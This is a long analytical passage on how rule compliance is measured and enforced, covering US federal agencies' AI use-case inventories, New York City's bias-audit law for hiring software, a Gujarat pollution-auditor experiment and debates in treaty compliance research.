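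The number of active systems is uncertain too. AI Analytics counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses not yet deployed and 314 retired ones, which leaves 338 in none of these stages. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* gives an official figure of 1,818 uses deployed or in pilots. That equals the sum of the deployed uses, the pilots and the 338, so the official figure seems to include every entry without a clear stage.

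Agencies presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact and then decided they were not. Counting them would raise the high-impact total by a quarter. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all.

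An agency that uses software to rank tips for investigators, for example, can say that the ranking is not the principal basis for any decision, because an investigator decides what to do about each tip. But if staff have time to read only the first hundred tips, the rest go unread because of their ranking. The memorandum's discussion of risk covers AI that "merely informs" a decision and AI that takes no action and alerts no one, but its definition of high-impact AI is narrower.

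The figure of 110 probably also understates how often agencies made this choice. The memorandum's wording applies the presumption only to listed uses in which the AI already serves as a principal basis. An agency that read this literally could record a use as simply "not high-impact", which would leave it out of the 110.

Agencies reported little information on safeguards. In AI Analytics' table, they left each safeguard field blank for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. Many of those blanks are legitimate because the uses aren't deployed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information.

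That finding may not reflect what agencies had reported after the deadline. It implies that fewer than 67 high-impact uses had complete information, even if all 445 had been deployed. Yet in April, Veterans Affairs alone filled in the nine fields for 90 uses. Either Brookings analysed entries from before that update, or it judged that some completed fields still lacked what OMB had asked for.

### How agencies met the deadline

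In April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Its article on the results, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes fifteen of them by name. Most of the agencies that had published something had used one or more of five routes.

| Route | What the memorandum requires | What agencies reported |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguards | Documentation of every minimum practice | Veterans Affairs completed the fields for 90 deployed uses, and Labor said its one high-impact use complied |
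| Take the use out of service | A safe end to its operation | Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Change the label | A written explanation, if the use is of a presumed kind | Energy relabelled two deployed uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relabelled one use |
| Waive a practice | A risk assessment, yearly renewal and a public summary | Energy waived the independent review for one use |
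| Declare no high-impact uses | A process for deciding which uses are high-impact | The National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Small Business Administration identified none |

All five are legitimate, so an agency could comply fully without adding any safeguards. They differ in whether anything changed for the people affected. When an agency retires a tool that can't meet the requirements, nobody is exposed to it any longer, and the rule has worked as intended. Veterans Affairs' four withdrawals look like the best evidence that the deadline changed conduct. They were about 4% of the department's deployed high-impact uses, a believable rate after two years of preparation. An auditor could confirm them by checking that clinics and offices no longer run the software.

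The 90 completed entries are harder to assess. They include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and these tools could injure patients if they perform poorly. Completed fields show that someone answered the questions, but not how well the tools work or how carefully staff tested them. Friedler noted that the department's 2024 inventory had explained its precautions in more detail than the 2025 release. She acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care and publishing less about it.

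Software keeps running when an agency relabels it instead of retiring it, but relabelling can still be right. Energy's two relabelled uses were Microsoft's Copilot office assistant and a related product, Copilot Studio, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. OMB treats drafting text, summarising reports and writing code with AI as routine enough for agencies to report in bulk. Whoever first labelled an office assistant high-impact may have been overcautious, and if so, the department corrected a mistake. EPA's relabelled use, a records management system, could be a similar case.

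Brookings offers some support for this charitable view. It matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label under the new rules, and eight other uses gained one. Far fewer would have kept the label if agencies had been relabelling wholesale to escape the safeguards. But the comparison covers only uses whose names stayed the same. Agencies also downgraded 32 uses, including nine in the Justice Department's law enforcement work and some that help FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

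The timing is also a reason for caution. Before the deadline, a high-impact label meant some extra paperwork, but afterwards it could force an agency to switch off a tool its staff relied on. That gave agencies an incentive to find that a use had never met the definition, and some did so in the weeks when the incentive was strongest. The only way to tell whether they were right is to read their written explanations, which would need to describe what staff do with the output.

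### Almost no waivers

An agency that could not meet a requirement but needed to keep its software was supposed to seek a waiver. Hardly any agencies did so publicly. The one waiver FedScoop describes is for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from documents. The Department of Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found about twenty of the plans that agencies had to publish by September 2025. Most plans described a procedure for granting waivers, but none mentioned a waiver the agency had granted, and only four agencies confirmed that they had no AI use that needed a waiver. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy due at the same time.

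OMB extended the deadline for 206 AI uses. Little more than a year later, waivers had almost disappeared, although the required practices were largely the same. Agencies may have used the extra time to finish the work, retired or relabelled the difficult cases, or granted waivers without publishing them. Each explanation is probably true in some cases.

Under the incentive model, relabelling would probably be popular. An agency that issues a waiver admits that a high-impact system lacks a safeguard, and must justify the waiver in a risk assessment, renew it every year and summarise it for the public. Relabelling takes at most one written explanation, with no yearly renewal. Under Vought's memorandum, agencies must also publish a summary of each relabelling decision, but OMB's later guidance gives publishing instructions and a date only for waivers.

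### Statements that did not match the inventory

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards. But its updated inventory showed that NASA was still developing the monitoring procedures and had not completed the independent review. If the AI was fully deployed, the memorandum required NASA to finish the review, waive it or stop using the AI. The spokesperson may have meant that the important protections existed and only formalities remained. Even so, the inventory is more credible because it is more specific and less flattering to NASA.

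The State Department said it had not decommissioned any uses, but its new inventory listed one high-impact use, which had been a pilot earlier in the year, as retired. The entries for its other two high-impact uses had no information about appeals. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, said it had not needed to end any use for non-compliance. Its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so readers could not tell which ones the deadline applied to.

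EPA was more open about falling short. It listed one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements, and said it was still confirming the status of its systems. Under the memorandum, this is the clearest breach in FedScoop's survey, because the deadline had passed and the use was still deployed. The breach is visible only because EPA reported it, and an agency that had relabelled the same system or published nothing would have looked at least as compliant.

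FedScoop found these discrepancies by comparing what agencies told reporters with what they put in their inventories. Because both accounts come from the agencies, this method can expose contradictions but can't show whether accounts that match are true.

### The agencies that published nothing

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop published its survey, and did not answer its questions. Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services together account for 171 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%. A compliance rate based only on the agencies that responded would therefore leave out much of the AI the rule is meant to control.

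One missing case is Mobile Fortify, an app that Homeland Security labels high-impact. Agents use it to photograph a person and search a biometric database for a match. Biometric identification by law enforcement is presumed high-impact under the memorandum, and a false match could lead to a wrongful detention. Without an update, the public could not tell whether the department had tested the app, waived a requirement or missed the deadline.

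Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected that as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year. A department can also do the work but publish it late, so a missing update doesn't prove that safeguards were absent. Transportation, for instance, had described an unusually thorough process in its 2025 plan, with a special committee to review risks and a database to track every high-impact decision and waiver. The missing update might have helped show whether that process operates as described or is a case of decoupling.

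### What has come out since April

EPA kept revising its entries. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) offers a spreadsheet dated 4 May, a month after the deadline, and a machine-readable version dated 7 April. OMB's combined file seems to have changed less. Government Executive reported that the file was last updated on 14 April, and the tables AI Analytics rebuilt from it in August still showed 3,611 uses and 445 high-impact ones. Readers who rely on the combined file may miss later changes on agencies' own websites.

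Auditors have checked two of the inventories against other evidence. The Small Business Administration had told GAO that it had no AI uses to report for the 2022 inventory. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* describes a May 2026 report that the agency had deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans by 2021. The agency has since stopped using the tool, but if it was still using it in 2022, what it told GAO was wrong. The agency had an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024 but did not publish its first inventory until March 2026.

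According to GAO (2026), officials could not establish why earlier inventories had never appeared, and blamed missing records and staff turnover. This looks more like neglect than concealment, which makes the agency's more recent report of no high-impact uses easier to believe. That report is also plausible because the agency had almost no AI in operation. By March 2025 it had stopped, paused or never deployed all 21 uses on its internal list, and in April 2026 the pause still covered everything except seven projects at or before the pilot stage.

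The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in its inventory in June 2025. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 of them were left out of the public inventory because they were too sensitive or counted as exempt research. So even a complete and accurate public inventory would have shown only about half of the agency's AI uses.

The auditors also found several AI tools missing from the internal inventory. IRS officials said staff were using them to help build criminal cases against suspected tax cheats, according to GAO's account of the audit. Some of the tools might not count as high-impact if investigators treat their output as one lead among many. But nobody at the IRS could have properly decided whether a tool was high-impact if it was not on the list, and nobody would have asked the people using it about safeguards. The auditors learned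 of the tools by talking to officials, and could not have found them from OMB's nine fields.

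## What weak checks miss in New York City's hiring algorithm law

In New York City, two public bodies reviewed the same companies' audits of hiring software and came to very different conclusions. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, requires these audits. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### What employers must do

The law applies to *automated employment decision tools*. These are programs that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion, such as by scoring résumés. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information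 about the audit is public, and candidates have received a notice.

The auditor must be independent. The employer must post a summary of the audit results "clearly and conspicuously" on its website and tell candidates which qualifications the tool assesses, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. The notice to candidates must also explain how to ask for an alternative, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

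The audit's central figure is the *impact ratio*, which compares how a tool treats groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under the four-fifths rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies if it commissions the audit, posts the summary and notifies candidates, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

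### Who decides whether the law covers a tool

Under DCWP's rule, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including human judgment. California's inventory law is broader because it covers scores that merely assist a decision.

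Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, and experience and an interview 30% each. The law covers its tool because the score outweighs every other criterion. The second weights all three equally, so the law doesn't apply unless the employer also uses the score to overrule people. Applicants to either company can't see the weights. Many hiring managers probably don't use explicit weights at all, which makes it hard to prove an employer wrong about whether the law applies.

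The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the law does not apply to tools that only scan a bank of résumés or invite people to apply. The city keeps no public register of audits, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool isn't covered.

### Why a missing audit is not a violation

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer in autumn 2023. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, they confirmed 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

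Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether the 95% of these employers with no visible audit broke the law, and call this situation *null compliance*. Only some of the possible explanations are violations. An employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have kept its results private, sent notices by email, or posted the documents where the students didn't find them.

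It is unknown how many of the 391 employers the law covers. If it covered 20, the 18 audits would mean that 90% had met this duty, but if it covered 200, the rate would be 9%. Some of the 18 may also fall outside the law. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer that its tool did not meet the law's definition.

The employers' own answers made compliance look perfect, since none of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails reported a violation. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, two sent audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That last reply is some evidence that the law changed conduct, but it doesn't show whether applicants there were better off with human reviewers.

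Employers with poor results have a reason to keep them private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum city fine for not complying at $547,500 a year. With a 1% chance of discovery, the expected fine (qs in the incentive model) is at most $5,475, and the expected legal cost of publishing a bad result could easily exceed that.

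### What 116 published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, which the law allows when there are too few records of actual applicants. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and some test data gave every group the same selection rate. Three-quarters of the reports used real records, but auditors may pool these across employers. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data.

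The median is also a poor guide to how employers use scores. Two groups can have equal shares above the median while one has a far smaller share in the top 5%. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would then interview that group at a much lower rate, but its audit would show an impact ratio of 1.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect the impact ratio. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between *s*/(*a* + *x*), if none of them advanced, and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*), if all did. Adding 25 unknown applicants to the earlier example puts the women's rate between 40/125 = 0.32 and 65/125 = 0.52. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between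 0.64 and 1.04.

On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%. These percentages measure the uncertainty the audits leave, not how many tools discriminate.

The audits also had more obvious faults. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the law's formula divides by the highest rate. In 86%, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. They also found only 13 successors from 2024 for the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool.

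The results also show that some employers publish unfavourable figures, which complicates the suspicion that employers publish only good news. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit can contain up to 23 ratios, counting each combination of sex and race, so many audits can include a low ratio even if only a small share of all ratios are low.

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of these problems to breaches of the law, and many of the weak audits seem to have been lawful. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wants stronger rules, but people who sell audits have raised similar concerns. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability, the choice of metrics and the range of groups covered among the difficulties they faced.

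### One problem or seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office then reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. The 32 names came from Cornell and ACLU publications, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits itself.

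If all 17 were violations and DCWP's single finding was among them, DCWP detected one in 17, or about 6%. If its finding was a separate violation, it detected one in 18. But nobody has proved that the 17 were violations. If only ten were, the detection rate was 10%, and if only five were, 20%. The state auditors may also have missed some violations, which would lower the rate.

At a detection rate of 6%, a clean review is weak evidence of compliance. If ten companies each had one violation and DCWP had a 6% chance of noticing each, it would miss all ten more than half the time (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54).

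The number of problems doesn't determine the share of companies in violation, because one company can have several problems. By DCWP's count, 31 of the 32 companies (97%) had no problem. If each of the 17 problems was at a different company, only 15 companies (47%) had none. If six companies accounted for all of them, 26 (81%) had none.

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither in these reviews. The state auditors may also have read the rules more strictly. DCWP told them it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Neither review could support a claim about employers in general, because both covered only companies that had published an audit.

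### Why few complaints say little

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. The state auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's information and complaints line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. On one call, they were told to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt report that real complaints were extremely rare.

Misrouting alone can't explain why there are so few complaints. If three-quarters of them were misrouted, the total would be about four times DCWP's count, which is still very small for a city with millions of workers. Most violations probably never lead to a complaint. Applicants first have to know that software scored them, and an employer that illegally sends no notice withholds the main clue. They then have to establish that no audit exists and guess how much weight the score had. Trained students often failed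 to find the documents in half an hour, after clicking through an average of 17 or more pages.

Suppose one affected applicant in 100 suspects a violation, one in 20 of those complains, and a quarter of the complaints reach DCWP. The agency would then hear from one affected applicant in 8,000.

### What the city agreed to change

DCWP accepted 10 of the state auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt report. It promised staff training, better tracking, and clearer instructions for complaints. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

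DCWP declined to research why complaints are so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations the auditors had identified, citing limited resources. The public may therefore never learn how many of the 17 were actual violations. The state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement, though Wright and colleagues had read it as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative.

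Before the state audit, DCWP rarely took enforcement action and did not follow up to make sure employers had fixed the problems. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office and chose Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as DCWP commissioner. Their early initiatives concerned hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that by October Levine had outlined an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

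In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms have a commercial reason to stress the risk of enforcement. More staff and a stated interest in algorithms make action under Local Law 144 more likely, but they don't show that DCWP has fined anyone under the law or that its reviews now find more violations.

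### The Gujarat experiment

Even a careful DCWP review would depend on what the bias auditors report, and employers or software vendors choose and pay those auditors. The law requires that an auditor have no financial stake in the company or the result, but an auditor who hopes for repeat business still has a reason to please the client.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much such an arrangement can distort reports. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who had to measure pollution at three visits a year and report to both the plant and the state regulator. An auditor could lose certification for inaccurate reports and could serve the same plant for only three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurement at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently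 weren't taking all the readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. For two years, they assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

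Near the end, the engineers also checked a sample of those other plants. The table gives approximate shares calculated from the results for all pollutants.

| Readings above the legal limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment and central payment |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| According to the engineers | 44% | 39% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported only about 35% as many excessive readings as the engineers found. Under the new one, they reported about 86% as many, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

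The false readings tended to look unremarkable. Auditors paid by the plants reported that 73% of plants had airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. A regulator who saw only the auditors' figures might have thought the plants were controlling their pollution just enough to comply.

Plants in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports and act on them. The regulator had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. It is unclear whether the scheme led more plants to submit an audit. In the second year 70% did, compared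 with 64% of the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

### What this implies for bias auditors

The experiment suggests that formal independence is a weak safeguard when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The same concern applies to outside evaluators working inside AI companies. New York could assign bias auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of their work. Adopting only one of these measures might achieve little. Duflo and colleagues tested their changes together and argue that each supports the others. Without repeat checks, for example, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep attracting business.

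Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and bias audits do differ from the audits they studied. Gujarat's auditors falsified readings to keep plants under a legal limit. The studies of Local Law 144 don't show bias auditors doing this, and the law sets no limit, although the four-fifths rule gives employers a number to aim for. A bias auditor can also produce a flattering result without falsifying any figures, through the choice of test data or pooled records. A second team checking the audit would therefore have to start from the employer's own applicant records, since repeating the calculation on the same data would give the same ratio.

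Employers can also withhold an unfavorable result after an honest audit. In Gujarat, auditors sent each report directly to the regulator, but in New York the employer decides whether to post its audit. If audits became more honest, employers might publish fewer of them, because more would show unfavorable results. Requiring auditors to file their reports directly with DCWP would address this better than changing who pays them.

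More accurate audits might also change behavior less in New York than in Gujarat. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant for the pollution an audit revealed. DCWP can fine an employer for a missing audit but not for the bias an audit reveals, so applicants, courts or other agencies would have to act on the results. Changing how auditors are paid also wouldn't affect an employer that has decided the law doesn't cover its tool.

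## Rules that ask for little

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias, so even honest audits need not change how an employer hires. When a rule requires little, everyone can comply, report it truthfully and pass an honest inspection while behaving much as they would have without the rule. Researchers who study treaties have argued about this for thirty years, because governments choose which treaties to sign and then mostly keep them.

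### The managerial school

In the early 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers who had held senior posts in the US government, asked why states sometimes break treaties they have signed. Most states seemed to comply with most of their treaties, even though punishment was rare. Chayes and Chayes concluded that states rarely break treaties on purpose. More often, the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or staff to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed since it signed. Critics call researchers who share this outlook the *managerial school*, because they treat violations as problems to manage.

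If the managerial school is right, penalties are often a poor response. A fine doesn't help a government that has too few inspectors to police its factories. Sanctions by a single country tend to work only when a powerful state imposes them on a weak one, which makes them look unfair. A state that retaliates by breaking the treaty too may hurt members that complied and start a cycle of retaliation. The school therefore recommends better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and above all transparency. A state has less to gain from a violation if it expects others to discover it, even without sanctions.

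The argument is strongest for rules that nobody gains by breaking. Pilots and air traffic controllers need to use the same radio frequencies, and a pilot who chose a different one would mainly endanger their own aircraft. Nearly everyone follows such a rule without the threat of punishment, and it is still very useful.

### The selection argument

In the best-known reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is generally high and enforcement rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary.

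They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who supports cuts to music funding. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that kept its funding. Orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. Unless she accounts for the difficulty of the music, she can't learn much about the effect of the cuts from the number of mistakes.

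Governments can choose easy treaties, and AI companies that write their own pledges can do the same. Governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect members to break repeatedly, so existing treaties are disproportionately easy to keep. High compliance with them doesn't show that states would also keep more demanding ones.

A treaty's *depth* corresponds to the difficulty of the music. Downs and colleagues define depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done from their conduct when the treaty was signed or from the trend beforehand. They use this definition because the ideal measure, the share of the possible benefits of cooperation that a treaty captures, requires comparison with a perfect treaty, which nobody can identify.

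The two estimates can differ widely. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and a treaty limits it to 80 tonnes in four years' time. Compared with current emissions, the treaty requires a cut of 20 tonnes. But if emissions were already falling by 5 tonnes a year, they would have reached 80 without the treaty, so its depth is zero.

A shallow treaty can still be worth having. In some policy areas states have little to gain from cooperating, so even an ideal treaty would look shallow. Downs and colleagues object only to using the compliance record of shallow treaties to predict how states would behave under deeper ones.

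### How much punishment a deeper rule needs

Downs and colleagues use a model of trade between two countries to connect depth with enforcement. Without a treaty, each country charges a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both would benefit from cutting tariffs together, but each would gain more in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut its tariff as agreed. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

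Suppose that after any violation both countries return to their old tariffs for *n* periods. A country that cheats gains an extra amount *G* once, and then loses the treaty's benefit, *B*, in each of those periods. Countries care somewhat less about later periods, so the model multiplies a payoff by a discount factor, *δ*, for each period of delay. Cheating doesn't pay if

G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

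With a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%, the sum in brackets takes these values.

| Length of punishment | Largest gain from cheating that it deters |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.95 times the treaty's benefit per period |
| 2 periods | 1.85 times |
| 10 periods | 7.6 times |
| Forever | 19 times |

In the model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment to sustain it. The deepest cut that any punishment can sustain is 37.19%. Beyond that, the gain from cheating is more than 19 times the treaty's benefit per period, so even permanent retaliation is too weak. Less patient governments could sustain only smaller cuts. With a discount factor of 0.8, a cheater facing permanent retaliation loses only four times the benefit per period.

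The 37.19% depends on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues assumed, so it can't be used to estimate real tariffs. The calculation also assumes that the other country notices the violation, since undetected cheating can't be punished. The more general result is that deeper agreements need stronger punishment whenever members are tempted to cheat.

### What evidence would separate the two views

High compliance with little enforcement fits both views, so we can't use it to choose between them. A better test is how much weakly enforced treaties require states to change their conduct. If enforcement hardly matters, many treaties should have produced large changes without serious penalties. If it does matter, weakly enforced treaties that require large changes should be rare, or states should often break them.

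Downs and colleagues find few deep treaties among US arms control agreements since 1945. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. SALT II allowed the two sides to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. That applies to the protocol's early years, and later amendments required much more.

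Other arms treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The intermediate-range missile treaty eliminated a class of weapons in Europe, and START cut the warheads it covered by about 40%, yet neither relied on formal penalties. They answer that the usual estimates of depth compare these treaties with the plans of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. But the two sides signed the missile treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. If they can set aside every deep treaty that coincided with political change, their theory becomes hard to test.

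Some violations appear deliberate. Under the naval treaty of the 1920s, a Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%, which is hard to blame on vague wording or inability to comply. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, governments often broke the rules to satisfy domestic industries. These cases refute the claim that deliberate violations never matter, but they don't show how common such violations are, since Downs and colleagues chose them as counterexamples.

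The record of oil tankers partly supports both sides. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged roughly three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner complied, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports the managerial school's faith in transparency. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Near-perfect compliance is more impressive here than under SALT I because owners had strong reasons not to install the tanks.

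A better test would follow one set of rules as they became stricter, and the history of world trade rules comes close. When the World Trade Organization replaced GATT in 1995, members took on deeper commitments and made permission to retaliate almost automatic. Under GATT, they had authorised sanctions only once. This fits the view that deeper commitments require enforcement, although governments keen on freer trade may simply have wanted both.

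Researchers can also compare states that join a treaty with similar states that don't. In 2005, Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied to Jana von Stein in a debate about whether treaties change what members do or mainly attract states that already intend to comply. Their work suggests both happen, but they disagreed about how much each matters.

Some political scientists concluded that researchers should stop studying compliance and measure only changes in behaviour. Tonya Putnam defended studying compliance in a 2020 talk at Stanford University, *Resurrecting Compliance in Assessing Law's Impact on Behavior*. Putnam argued that rules separate permitted from forbidden conduct, so a study of their influence needs some account of where that boundary lies.

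A rule's depth, meaning how far it departs from existing conduct, also depends on how the rule is interpreted. California's inventory law, for example, required more of agencies once they accepted that it covered risk scores, although its text had not changed. A compliance rate still matters, but readers need to know which interpretation of the rule it uses and how demanding that interpretation is.

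### Whaling limits that rarely bound

Whaling had both problems, with an overall limit that required little and false reports of compliance with stricter rules. Fifteen nations signed a whaling convention in 1946, and the Soviet Union was among its members. The convention created the International Whaling Commission, which set a yearly Antarctic catch limit in *blue whale units*. One unit equalled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, based on how much oil each was thought to yield. Other rules set seasons and minimum lengths, and banned killing some species.

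Reported compliance with the limit was nearly perfect, and the commission's history supports Raustiala's explanation that the quotas roughly matched demand. In 1954 its scientific advisers recommended lowering the limit from 15,500 units to 14,500, but members refused to lower it even by 500, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*. In 1958 the Netherlands, which disputed the evidence that whales were declining, proposed raising the limit to 16,000. A study published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, argues that governments and companies used whaling agreements to protect profits and keep out competitors, often while talking about conservation.

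The 1959–60 season had no common limit. Norway and the Netherlands had withdrawn from the convention, and each country set its own maximum. The total catch was 15,512 units. Ivashchenko and Clapham give the earlier limit as 14,500, while a summary from the time, *International Whaling Commission*, gives it as 15,000, so the catch was only 3 to 7% above the old limit, or somewhat more if the total relied on false Soviet figures. The national maximums might have restrained some fleets, but the Norwegian, Dutch and British fleets could not reach theirs.

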